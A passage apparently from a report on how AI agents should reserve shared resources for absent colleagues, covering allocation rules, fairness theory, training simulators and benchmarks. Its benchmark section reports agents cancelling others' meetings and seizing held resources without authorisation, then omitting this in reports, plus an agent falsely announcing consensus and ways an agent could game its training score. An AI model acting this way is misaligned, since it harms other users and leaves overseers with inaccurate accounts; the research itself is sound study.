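The quality of a forecast is a question of fact, but the agent may have to commit before it has enough evidence to answer it. The institute then has to decide how much it is willing to lose if the forecast is wrong. *Online Allocation with Unknown Shared Supply* (2026) gives figures for a manager who must also predict how much there will be to share. Ignoring some additional terms, a rule that stays within 10% of the lowest possible cost when predictions are right can reach about three times that cost when they are wrong. If the manager accepts 20% instead, the cost when predictions are wrong can reach 1.8 times the lowest possible. The paper proves that every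 rule faces this kind of trade-off, even one that makes random choices.

Even a poor forecast can be worth using if the agent keeps a minimum guarantee. In simulations by Balseiro and colleagues, rules that combined a forecast with such a guarantee still did better than Ball and Queyranne's reserve when the forecast was very noisy.

### Whether unused days can come back

The compute example assumes that unclaimed days are wasted. Suppose instead that the present teams can still get a value of s from each day the agent returns to them. The agent should then add days to the reserve until

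3 × P(D > y) + s × (1 − P(D > y)) = 1.

| Value of a returned day, s | Best reserve | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 172 |
| 1 | 90 | 190 |

When unclaimed days can be released at full value, a wrong forecast also does almost no harm. If demand is really between 0 and 30, reserves of 40, 50 and 60 all yield 130. An institute that can make release easier may gain more from doing so than from improving its forecast.

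Deadlines can reverse this. Suppose the agent reserves six machines for all ten days, and the robotics team reports at the end of the fifth day that it needs none. By then, half of the reserve has expired. If the present teams also had a deadline that day, the other 30 machine-days are worth little to them. The agent can estimate s by checking its logs for when absent teams replied and whether anyone used the machine-days it returned.

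When spoilage dates are uncertain, Banerjee and colleagues recommend estimating each date cautiously and giving out the goods with the earliest dates first, because an average date doesn't reflect the risk of early spoilage. An agent could treat uncertain project deadlines the same way and first use the days that may lose their value soonest.

Whether to release unused reserved places can also be a question of values. Indian public universities reserve 15% of places for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes, which are legal categories for historically disadvantaged groups. Aygün and Turhan (2021), in *How to De-reserve Reserves*, explain that unfilled places for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes stay empty. Since a 2008 Supreme Court judgment, universities have had to open unfilled places for Other Backward Classes to other applicants. In government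 hiring, unfilled places in all three categories stay empty. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) calls reserves that nobody else can use "hard" and those that others can use "soft".

An empty place helps no applicant that year, but a soft reserve gives power to whoever decides when it has gone unclaimed. According to *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (2026), universities may release places reserved for Other Backward Classes only when no candidates from those classes with the minimum qualifying marks remain. A higher minimum mark therefore gives more of these places to other applicants. A shorter reply deadline has the same effect on machine-days. If the agent gives the robotics team one day to answer instead of four, it will probably release more of the team's reserve, even though the team's needs haven't changed.

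### What a day is worth to each team

The figure of 3 is itself a preference the agent hasn't yet asked about. If the absent team's days are worth less than 1.5 each, a reserve of 60 does worse than no reserve. At 1.2, the reserves of 40 and 50 also do worse than no reserve.

The agent can't learn this figure by watching the team make its own decisions. The team would prefer 40 days to 20, and would rank its own jobs in the same order, whether each day is worth 1.5 or 10 on the present teams' scale. But the best reserve is 30 days if each day is worth 1.5 and 81 if each is worth 10. To compare the two sides, the agent needs a common measure, and every measure favours someone. Counting published results favours teams whose work produces papers quickly. If the agent instead gives teams credits and watches how they spend them, it learns how badly each team wants these days compared with its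 own later ones, but the institute must first decide how many credits each team deserves.

Evidence can improve a measure once the institute has chosen one. Managers could, for example, compare the results of past projects with the machine time they used. They would still have to choose what the agent should do with the comparison. Suppose the robotics team can use 90 days, and treat the present teams as one party:

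| The agent's aim | Days for the robotics team if each is worth 3 | Days if each is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 90 | 90 |
| Largest product of the two benefits | 50 | 50 |
| Largest benefit for the worse-off side | 25 | 9 |

The third aim gives the robotics team the fewest days because each day is worth so much to it. If each day is worth 3, its 25 days are worth 75, the same as the present teams' 75 days. Maximizing the product gives an equal split whatever the value, because multiplying one side's benefits by ten multiplies every possible product by ten and leaves the best division unchanged. An agent that can't compare the teams' values therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to respect equal shares.

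Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, place all three aims in one family. For principals with benefits u₁ to uₙ, the agent maximises

((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α)).

When α is 0, the formula gives the average benefit. A larger α gives more weight to those who have least. As α approaches 1, maximising the formula amounts to maximising the product of the benefits, and as α grows without limit, only the smallest benefit counts.

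They then ask how well an agent can do if principals arrive one at a time, each gains in proportion to the amount it receives, and the agent knows how their values are distributed. The answer depends on whether the allocation has to be fair on average over many schedules or in each schedule separately. The table gives the guaranteed fraction of what a prophet with the same aim would achieve:

| Aim | Fair on average | Fair every time |
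|---|---|---|
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Product | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worst-off | 1/2 | 1/n |

An equal split always gives the largest product, so the agent can match the prophet without knowing anything about later arrivals. Protecting the worst-off principal every time is much harder. With ten principals, the agent can guarantee only a tenth of the prophet's result, and an equal split already guarantees that much.

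The usefulness of records also depends on the aim. One past value per principal is enough to guarantee half of the prophet's total, but if the aim is to protect the worst-off on average, no finite number of past values can guarantee more than 1/n. In the hard cases, one principal gains so little from each unit that it needs almost the whole resource to do as well as the others, and that principal can't be identified from the records. An institute with a short record that wants to protect the worst-off may therefore have to settle for equal shares.

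### Who counts as absent

The equal share is 50 days only if there are two parties. If the agent also counts a researcher who joins next month, each party's share falls to a third. The institute will hire more people after her, and outside groups might apply for machine time if they knew they could. With 99 absent parties, the present teams would share one machine-day.

A forecast works with a long list of possible claimants because it weights each claim by its probability. The 20 small teams with a 5% chance each of needing a day justified one reserved day between them, and 1,000 people with a 0.1% chance each would also justify one. Equal shares require a fixed list of claimants, so someone has to decide who has *standing*, meaning a claim that the agent must take into account.

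The institute could give standing to everyone it has promised support, such as employees and people with signed contracts. This rule is easy to check, but it lets the institute exclude people by promising them nothing. The institute could instead count everyone the decision affects, which is closer to the reason for having principals at all. But this might include patients who would benefit from the robotics team's work. Who is affected can also depend on the decision, since the institute may hire a new group only if it has machines to offer.

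A narrower test is whether someone could use the resource before it expires. This excludes next year's recruits from a ten-day schedule but includes them in a decision to sell the machines. It is also the only one of these tests that the agent can apply mainly by checking facts. An institute could use it to shorten the list, then guarantee shares to the people on the list it has made promises to and use a forecast to set a small common reserve for the rest. Its managers should decide whether it owes anything to people outside the list, which is a question of values, before they know which teams will be away.

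Someone may also have to speak for the absent team and estimate what it will need. An engineer who stayed behind knows the work but gains from a large reserve, while the head of a present team gains from a small one. Critics doubted the independence of the asbestos trusts' representatives for a similar reason. If the agent makes the estimate, it both argues the absent team's case and decides the outcome. The institute would do better to appoint someone who gains nothing from the size of the reserve, and to let the team replace that person's estimate with its own as soon as it can. The institute can judge the spokesperson by comparing past estimates with what absent teams later used.

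### Inflated claims and invented colleagues

Suppose the present teams need 90 days and the robotics team needs 40. If the agent cuts both claims in the same proportion, the robotics team gets 31 days if both sides claim what they need. If the robotics team claims 60 instead, it gets the 40 it needs. The present teams then get 60 days instead of 69, so they have a reason to raise their own claim.

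Lariviere and Cachon prove in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) that many rules for dividing a supplier's scarce stock among retailers encourage them to order more than they need. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, from the same year, they show that cutting all orders by the same proportion may leave no stable set of orders. A retailer can then justify any order above its needs, however large.

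Under *uniform allocation*, everyone gets the same amount except those who ask for less. The robotics team would get 40 days if it asked for 40. If it asked for 60, it would get 50, ten of which it couldn't use. Each retailer therefore does best by ordering what it needs. But Lariviere and Cachon also prove that no rule that leads to honest orders can maximise the retailers' total profit. An institute that wants honest claims may have to accept a lower total benefit.

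People don't always follow their incentives. In an experiment described by ZLC, a logistics institute in Zaragoza, participants ordered their true demand 45% of the time under uniform allocation and less than 10% of the time under two other rules, one of which used proportional cuts. The better incentives under uniform allocation reduced false orders, but more than half of orders were still false.

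Uniform allocation has its own weakness, because someone can get more by appearing as two people. If the robotics team lists a visiting group that doesn't exist, the team's share rises from 50 days to 67. Absent colleagues are especially easy to invent because the agent doesn't expect them to reply.

Todo, Mouri and colleagues (2012), in *False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms*, describe an auction in which the seller expects six bidders and watches the first two before selling to anyone. The first bidder has to leave before the second arrives, so she can't win. But if she adds a tiny bid under a false name, the watching period ends while she is still there, and she wins and pays almost nothing. They design rules that remove this incentive and don't depend on the number of bidders. With enough identical items and bidders who won't wait, one of these rules secures a quarter of the best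 possible total. They add that identity checks don't solve the problem completely, because people can ask friends to bid for them. Basing shares on staff numbers also helps here, because a team can't easily add approved staff.

Other rules encourage people to hide a claim. In 2015, India changed its admissions system for technical universities, which matches about 1.3 million applicants to 34,000 places. The new system fills the places, releases any that Other Backward Classes leave unfilled, and reruns the whole match until no such places remain. Aygün and Turhan show that some applicants can gain under this system by not declaring that they belong to a reserved category. Under their alternative, each university recalculates its own choices when places go unfilled, and an applicant never loses by declaring membership. An agent's reserve should meet the same standard, so that a team never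 loses days from the open pool by saying that it qualifies for reserved ones.

### Early and late claimants

A reserve rule can treat two equally valuable claims differently because one came first. *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (Arsenis and Kleinberg, 2022) defines two standards of fairness. *Time-independent fairness* means that a principal's chance of success with a claim of a given value doesn't depend on when it asks. *Identity-independent fairness* means that principals with equally valuable claims have the same chance of success.

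Consider again the two groups whose values for the lecture hall are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The table compares the rule with the best average result, which grants the first request only if it is worth more than 0.5, with a single threshold and with the best rule that meets both standards:

| Rule | Chance for a group with value 0.9 if first | Chance if second | Average result | Hall stays empty |
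|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 100% | 50% | 0.63 | 0% |
| Single threshold of 1/3 | 100% | 33% | 0.59 | 11% |
| Fair to both groups | 58% | 58% | 0.54 | 15% |

The fair rule ignores requests worth less than about 0.27. It grants the first request above that level with 58% probability and otherwise refuses it, so this random refusal reserves the hall for the second group, which hasn't yet asked. The second group then has the same 58% chance, because the hall is still free that often.

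Arsenis and Kleinberg prove that an agent can meet both standards and still get half of the prophet's average result for any list of independent values. They take the chance each value would have of being chosen under an upper limit on the prophet's result, then halve it. This leaves enough room for later groups, but the hall stays empty at least half of the time. If the agent must always grant the hall to someone, it can't guarantee any fixed share of the prophet's average result under either standard. Under identity-independent fairness, it can then do no better than pick a group at random.

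Equal treatment can also mean favouring people who ask less often. In another of Arsenis and Kleinberg's examples, one driver serves Odysseus, who wants a ride every day, and Penelope, who wants one on one day in ten on average. If the driver chooses at random when both ask, Penelope loses half her requests and Odysseus loses only 5% of his. If the driver instead chooses Penelope ten times out of eleven when both ask, each loses about 9%. A robotics team that is often away could claim similar priority when it returns.

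Differences in timing also give teams a reason to change when they ask. If the threshold falls as the deadline approaches, a team with a modest claim may do better by waiting. If the machines are likely to run out, a team may ask before it knows what it needs. The agent can detect either behaviour from its records if requests cluster just after the threshold falls, or arrive early and then change repeatedly.

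Buchbinder, Jain and Singh, in *Incentives in Online Auctions via Linear Programming*, study a seller who knows nothing about the bidders' values. The usual method is to watch the early bids without accepting any, so early bidders gain by arriving later. Their alternative can also accept early bids, and the chance of acceptance never rises as the sale goes on, which removes the incentive to wait. It picks the highest bidder 30% of the time, the most that any rule with this property can achieve, compared with 37% for the usual method.

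An institute might also try to prevent favouritism by hiding who is asking. *Identity-Truthful Online Decision-Making* (Ezra and Kantor, 2026) considers an agent that sees how much a claim is worth but learns who made it only after deciding. The paper's algorithm guarantees slightly more than half the average value achieved by the best rule that knows the order of arrival, and no algorithm can guarantee more than 81% of it.

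One of their examples has two principals. Half of the time, the first has a claim worth 1, and otherwise it wants nothing. The second usually has a claim worth 1 but occasionally has a very valuable one, so its average is almost 2. If the agent sees a claim worth 1, it can't tell whether the second principal is asking now or is still to come. Whether it accepts or refuses, it can average only 1.5, while an agent that knew the order would take the second principal's claim and average almost 2. An agent that reserves for absent principals has to know who has already asked, so an institute can't hide every claimant's identity without making its reserves less accurate.

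## Training agents to hold back

An agent can't reserve options for a team unless it notices that the team hasn't been consulted. Most new agents run on language models, which developers first train on large amounts of general text and then fine-tune to be assistants. The fine-tuning usually uses conversations with a single user, so it gives the models little practice at keeping track of people who haven't spoken.

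### One user, one score

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang and colleagues trace the problem to how training data is formatted. A typical example has a system role for the developer's instructions, one user role and one assistant role. When several people share an assistant, software usually pastes all their messages, labelled by name, into the single user role. Fine-tuning on such examples teaches the model to produce one best response to the whole text.

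Preference training makes the same assumption. Raters compare two responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a score r. The model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The score doesn't depend on who is rating. Suppose four teams prefer a schedule that gives them every machine, and the robotics team prefers one with a reserve. The four-to-one vote puts the full schedule ahead by ln 4, or about 1.4, whether the robotics team's days are worth 1.5 each or 10. If the robotics team is away and can't vote, the data contain no votes against the full schedule.

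Training of this kind can teach a model a great deal about the person it is talking to, but not who else has a stake in a decision, how likely they are to make a claim, or what their silence means. Newer methods for learning preferences have the same gap. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains an assistant to take notes on a user's preferences and rewards notes that cover every preference the user insisted on during the session, so the assistant gets no reward for noting a preference that nobody voiced. *PEARL* (2026) trains a time-management assistant to infer preferences over several rounds while acting on them. It compares each attempt only with others at the same round, because early results are noisier while the preferences are still unclear. That technique could help train an agent to set reserves, but the assistant still has only one user.

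An agent can learn to neglect someone even when it has no incentive to harm them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues describe a small simulated world in which a bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move any box at any time, but it learned to leave this one alone. Its user never needed to go to that corner, so freeing the bystander earned no reward.

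### An environment with hidden principals

A developer could give an agent the missing practice in a simulator. For the institute's agent, each training episode might run like this:

1. The simulator draws a set of principals and gives each one a need, a deadline and a value per machine-day.
2. It hides some of them. The agent sees the present teams' requests, the names of teams that haven't answered, and records of their past use. A few hidden principals, such as a new recruit, don't appear on any list.
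3. The agent asks questions, waits, or grants machine-days. It can't take back what it grants.
4. The simulator reveals some hidden principals, who claim what they can from the remaining days. In other episodes it reveals nobody.
5. It scores the outcome for every principal, including those who never answered.

The simulator can score outcomes for principals who stay silent because their needs are part of the simulation. A recruit who never wrote to the agent may still have looked for a free machine and found none. If the score came only from people who replied, her loss wouldn't count.

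This design is a proposal. Researchers have trained agents to act before they know a person's goal and to save capacity for later requests, but no published study appears to have combined the two for people who are absent when the agent commits.

### What the mix of episodes teaches

Take again the case in which the robotics team's field trial succeeds half the time, with any need from 0 to 90 days equally likely after a success and no need after a failure. With the values from the compute example, an agent trained for the highest average total would learn very different reserves from different sets of episodes:

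| Training episodes | Reserve learned | Average total in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The team never makes a claim | 0 | 100 |
| The trial always succeeds | 60 | 100 |
| The team always needs all 90 days | 90 | 77.5 |
| Successes and failures in the true proportion | 30 | 107.5 |

If no late claims arrive during training, an agent loses value with every day it reserves, so it learns to reserve none. An agent that always receives a late claim learns to reserve too many days, and in real use its reserve of 60 days does no better than no reserve.

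The developer can also vary the chance of success, q, from episode to episode and show the agent evidence about it, such as early news from the field. The agent can then learn a rule that responds to the evidence, which in this example is to reserve

90 × (1 − 1/(3q))

days, or none if q is at most one third.

An agent trained on real conversation logs could learn to reserve too little. In the earlier example, the team was half as likely to reply in time after a successful trial as after a failed one. If the developer keeps only conversations that ended with a reply, the trial succeeded in one out of three of them, and the best reserve for those cases is zero. The discarded conversations are the silent cases from before, where the trial succeeded in three out of four and the best reserve is 50 days. An agent trained only on conversations with replies would reserve nothing and average 100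 in the silent cases, when it could have averaged 131.

### Four training signals

The developer also has to decide what the score should reward, and the table compares four choices. If the robotics team gets fewer days than its need or its 50-day share, whichever is smaller, the fair-share penalty subtracts 2 for each missing day. The options bonus adds 0.5 for each day the agent leaves free tonight.

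| Training signal | Reserve if the trial always succeeds | Reserve if it succeeds half the time | Average total if it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 60 | 30 | 107.5 |
| Largest regret | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Total value with fair-share penalty | 60 | 50 | 104 |
| Total value with options bonus | 75 | 60 | 100 |

Scoring an agent on total value, counted once the simulator has revealed everyone's preferences, rewards it for reserving as Littlewood's rule would. But the agent may not learn to do this if absent teams are rare in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the same corner, the mouse can score almost perfectly by learning to go to that corner. Similarly, suppose only 2% of episodes have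 an absent team with a claim like the one in the compute example. An agent that always gives everything away loses 60 in each of those episodes, but only about 1% of its score overall. If training stops once the agent is within 2% of the best possible score, it might never correct this behavior.

Total value is also easy to inflate if it depends on what teams say their work is worth, because the agent could raise its score by encouraging them to call every job urgent. A simulator avoids this by scoring the agent with the values it sampled for each job, but a developer who later trains on real people's ratings loses that protection.

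*Regret* training uses an adversary that picks the episodes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent ignores absent teams, the adversary keeps picking episodes that involve them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the resulting agent does nearly as well as possible on any mix of the same situations. In their maze-like tests, agents trained with existing regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on random episodes, though they still failed in some cases. The method requires a reliable score in the rare episodes, so someone has to specify what the absent teams want.

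The main guarantee assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in. When it can't, the guarantee has to allow for regret that no policy could avoid. In the compute example this regret is 60, because any reserve wastes at least 60 days if the team needs none or loses at least 60 in value if it needs 90. An adversary could alternate between these two episodes forever, even though the agent had nothing left to learn from them. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) calls this problem *regret stagnation*. For tasks that end in success or failure, one alternative is to pick episodes with a high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This favours episodes the agent solves about half the time.

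Developers usually have to estimate regret, because they don't know the best possible policy. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes training a second agent and using the difference between the two agents' results as the estimate. If neither agent has learned to reserve options, both serve the absent team equally badly, and the estimated regret is zero. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that common estimates favour episodes the agent already solves. Its own estimate scores any episode that no attempt has solved as zero, to keep impossible episodes out of training. With hidden principals, this could remove the episodes the agent needs, since an agent that never reserves options will never serve the absent team.

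*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains one language model to serve any weighting of several objectives. Such training usually aims for the best average performance across weightings, but this method draws them from an adversarial distribution. The user still states the weighting in advance, so the model never has to act without knowing it.

The *fair-share penalty* protects an absent team whose work counts for little in the total. If the team's days were worth only 0.5 each and the trial always succeeded, the agent would reserve no days if it maximized only total value, but 50 days with the penalty added. The agent can avoid the penalty without helping the team by reserving days after the team's deadline, so the score should count only days the team can use. If the penalty depends on the need the team reports, the agent can also avoid it by persuading the team to ask for less.

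The *options bonus* rewards arrangements that suit many possible requests, but it can also reward inaction. The agent in the compute example would grant nothing if the bonus were above 1 per free day. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that open options are a poor measure of success. In one test, the policy that earned far more had used more of its capacity and finished with 43% of its service options still possible, while the weaker policy finished with 62%. A developer could reduce the problem by giving the bonus only for options that somebody later uses, but the agent would then learn little about useful precautions that happened not to be needed.

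### Learning a hidden objective while acting

In assistance games, as in the proposed simulator, the agent has to act while the objective is hidden. *AssistanceZero* used a building game based on Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the person's plan. The two gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

An assistant trained with a standard method of reinforcement learning, or trial and error, built none of the house. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to place few or none. It had failed to learn what people wanted, although its inaction looked like caution. A developer whose agent reserves a lot of machine time should therefore check whether the amount changes when the evidence about absent teams changes.

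The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and then added an incentive to place correct ones. Its share of the house rose to just 7%. They warn that rewarding only its own work could be dangerous, because an assistant might prevent the person from building in order to do the work itself. An agent scored only on the machine-days it allocates could likewise gain by stopping teams from arranging swaps among themselves.

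AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests moves for the assistant and estimates how well things will turn out. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before the assistant acts. The results with a simulated person were much better:

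| | Share of house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 71% | 200 | – |
| With standard method | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert.

Simulated people designed only to finish the house as well as possible worked much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. The best models combined planning with imitation of recorded play. A simulator for absent teams would need to be similarly realistic about how people answer messages when they are busy and how often they exaggerate.

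These results don't show that the assistant could reserve options well, because the person was present throughout and most mistakes were easy to fix. When the assistant built walls too high, the person broke one block and the assistant removed the rest, but no correction can bring back a machine-day that has already been used. The researchers also propose training language models this way, with one model playing a person who has a hidden task and another judging the outcome.

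In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove how well such learning can work in a simpler game. In each round, the person has a private preference and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

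The algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that total. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.1 without a code and 0.01 with one.

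The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant did earlier. It also requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm and act before the assistant in every round. It therefore doesn't cover a robotics team that says nothing until the agent has committed, or one that stops asking because earlier reserves were too small.

### Policies that learn restraint

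Wang and colleagues allow requests to depend on earlier allocations. They train an allocation policy against an adversary that chooses each request based on what remains, to keep revenue as low as possible. The policy receives each request before deciding how to respond. Forecasts or business rules can limit the adversary's choices so that the policy isn't trained on impossible requests.

On small problems, where the researchers could calculate the best worst-case revenue exactly, the trained policies reached 99.9% of it. Two established rules reached 93.5% and 75%, each on its own type of problem. On a larger problem with ten resources and ten periods, the trained policy earned 205 on average, compared with 121 for a rule that continually adjusts a price for each resource. The trained policy earned about 30 less than that rule over the first three periods and more than 110 more over the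 rest.

In a smaller version, the adversary first sent requests that could use either of two resources, then requests that all needed the same one. The pricing rule used up that resource early and left 60% of the other idle at the end. The trained policy learned to turn down some early requests and spread the rest over both resources.

This protection reduces performance when nobody is trying to exploit the policy. On random sequences in the larger problem, the policy's lowest fraction of the hindsight optimum was 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the pricing rule. The results show that training can produce useful restraint, but these policies are specialised networks that choose from a fixed set of actions, so the results don't show that a language model would learn to notice an absent colleague.

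### A trained disposition or an explicit rule

A developer can train a language model to decide how much to reserve, or have it pass a forecast to an explicit rule such as Littlewood's. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) offers some support for the first approach. The researchers trained several versions of a small language model on a tool-use task, each with a different objective. The version trained on scores from an exact calculation came closest to that calculation's decisions. The differences between versions persisted when the researchers reworded the task, but performance collapsed when they shuffled the tool descriptions, so the models had learned to use the descriptions' meaning. This support is limited because the task gave the models the relevant probabilities and a fixed list of actions.

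Without such training, language models can be poor at balancing shortages against waste. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) asked three models how much stock to order when demand averaged 150. In one case the best order was 225, but the models' orders stayed too close to the average. The same bias would pull a reserve in the compute example from 60 days towards 45. That would reduce average value by less than 4, but a reserve of 45 would lose 72 if late days were worth 10 each.

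Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared four ways to divide the work between a language model and a stocking rule, using Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, on 1,320 inventory problems. In each problem, how often stock should be left over depends on the ratio of the shortage loss to the sum of the shortage and surplus losses. In the compute example this ratio is 2/3, since an unmet day loses 2 and an unused one loses 1. The table shows how often stock was left over when the ratio was low and when it was high. The score is profit as a fraction of the most that perfect foresight could earn.

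| Who decides | Stock left over, ratio 0.50 | Stock left over, ratio 0.95 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 47% | 60% | 0.445 |
| Model forecasts, rule orders | 59% | 69% | 0.501 |
| Rule recommends, model orders | 67% | 74% | 0.538 |
| Model alone | 74% | 76% | 0.494 |

The more the model decided, the less its orders changed with the ratio. An agent with this fault would reserve nearly the same amount whether late claims were worth two or twenty times as much as present ones.

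The best way to divide the work between the model and the rule depended on whether the rule's assumptions held. When deliveries arrived on a known schedule, the best approach was to have the model forecast and the rule order. When delivery times varied and some orders never arrived, the rule alone scored 0.154, while the model with the rule's recommendation scored 0.385. Unlike the rule, the model could detect that an order was lost. An institute could similarly let its agent depart from the calculated reserve if the agent gives a reason, such as news that the field trial has ended early.

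In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people improved the results further when they made the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation and reasoning. They scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model and rule alone. When people could only give the model occasional guidance, the score was 0.464.

Language models can also choose or write the rule. *Large Language Model for Operations Research Formulation Selection in Multi-Warehouse Inventory Allocation* (2026) trained a model to pick one of four optimisation methods for each stock allocation at JD.com, a Chinese retailer, using the results of all four methods on past cases as the training signal. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, asked models to write allocation and scheduling algorithms from a mathematical description. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received one request per class of problem, and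 in all ten classes its average result was either better than the best published methods or within 0.1% of them. Results improved sharply across models released within eight months, so newer models may also be less prone to the stocking errors found in earlier ones.

The institute can read a written rule, test it on past schedules and change the value it assigns to late claims without retraining anything. But Baek gave the models every parameter exactly, and the resulting algorithm did much worse when one request covered too broad a class of problems. Nobody could give the institute's agent such a complete description, because part of its task is to find out who has not yet been consulted.

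For now, the evidence favours leaving the arithmetic to a rule and training the model to supply its inputs. The hidden-principal simulator could reward the model for listing the teams that haven't answered, estimating the chance and size of their claims, and asking useful questions. It could also reward recognising when the rule doesn't apply, for example because the robotics team needs all its machines on the same day. Researchers have tested this division of work on stock control, where customers' demand arrives whether or not anyone asks about it, but they still have to test it on people whose needs an agent could overlook.

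## Testing whether agents hold back

To reserve options well, an agent has to notice who hasn't replied, ask them if it can, and leave them usable options if it can't. Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly since 2025, but no published benchmark appears to test directly whether an agent leaves options for people it hasn't consulted.

### Finalising a meeting too early

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, the benchmark they introduced in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In their formal model, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

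w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves user i, and wᵢ is that user's weight. How well an action serves someone also depends on their authority and on private information, such as their calendar. The agent can choose only actions that a written policy allows. The policy might, for example, forbid it to follow a junior employee's request that conflicts with a manager's. Yang and colleagues fix the weights in advance, so they test whether a model follows a stated policy, and leave open whether it could work out how much each person's interests should count.

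The most relevant part is a meeting-scheduling test with 216 scenarios. In half of them, all participants say at the start when they are free. In the other half, they reveal some constraints only if the agent asks. The agent succeeds if it settles on a time that suits every required participant, and fails if it assumes someone is free without evidence.

| Model | Success when everyone states their availability | Success when the agent has to ask |
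|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 85% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 57% |

GLM-5.3 had the best overall result of the 26 models. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, succeeded in 23% of all scenarios and often committed before asking for missing information. In one transcript it proposed Wednesday at 10:30, and a participant replied that he could only do 11:00 or 14:00. The model announced a consensus and booked 10:30.

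The models struggled partly because they lacked information and partly because they had trouble keeping track of several people at once. When Yang and colleagues reran the test on four models with a single organiser who answered for everyone from their calendars, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, although the facts were the same. This may be because developers train models mostly on conversations with one user. An institute could help its agent by keeping a separate list of which teams have answered, so that the model doesn't have to work this out from a long conversation.

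The robotics team's silence is a harder problem than any in Muses-Bench, because the team may not reply before the agent has to commit, while the test's participants have an answer ready and give it when asked. Agents also get no credit for choosing a time that the group could easily change later. A language model plays the participants, so the results depend partly on how well it does this, and success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them.

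### Taking what someone else is using

In *CLASHBENCH*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when another task already holds a resource they need. They built 268 conflicts over resources such as disk space, GPUs, file locks, meeting rooms and calendars. To confirm that each conflict was real, they checked that the agent's task succeeded when the resource was free, ran into trouble while the other task held it, and succeeded again after the other task released it. The agent was technically able to stop the other task, but nobody had authorised it to. Xie and colleagues say the agent should look for a way to avoid the conflict and, if there is none, explain the problem and let the user decide.

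The test covered 17 models in three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in the Claude Code harness. In one run, a user asked for a room with eight seats, but a recurring team meeting already had the only suitable one. The agent cancelled that meeting, booked the room, and reported the booking without mentioning the cancellation.

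The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 65% of runs, and in more than two-thirds of those they deliberately interfered with the other task anyway. When they told the user about the conflict, they stopped and let the user decide only 19% of the time.

Xie and colleagues then also told agents that they were working in a shared space and should avoid affecting existing work. This reduced the rate of successful takeovers from 44.5% to 38.2%, but it didn't make agents more open about what they had done. Across all versions of the instructions, 32% of the deliberate takeovers ended with a report that mentioned neither the conflict nor the agent's interference.

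Xie and colleagues designed these cases as a stress test, so the rates don't show how often agents do this in everyday use. The cases also concern harm to existing users, whose tasks the agent can see running. A reserve protects people who have nothing running yet. An agent could leave every existing job alone and still give away all the free machines.

The results suggest that a reserve may not be safe once an agent has made it. In the group of cases where somebody else holds a lock or reservation, agents took it over in 54.5% of runs. Another team's agent might do the same to the robotics team's reserve. The institute should therefore have its scheduling software enforce the reserve, since an instruction to respect it would probably not be enough.

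### Overuse and underuse of shared resources

Other experiments study a *commons*, a resource that many people use and that renews itself if they leave enough of it. Restraint in a commons is a kind of reserve, because what users leave is available later. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve the resource.

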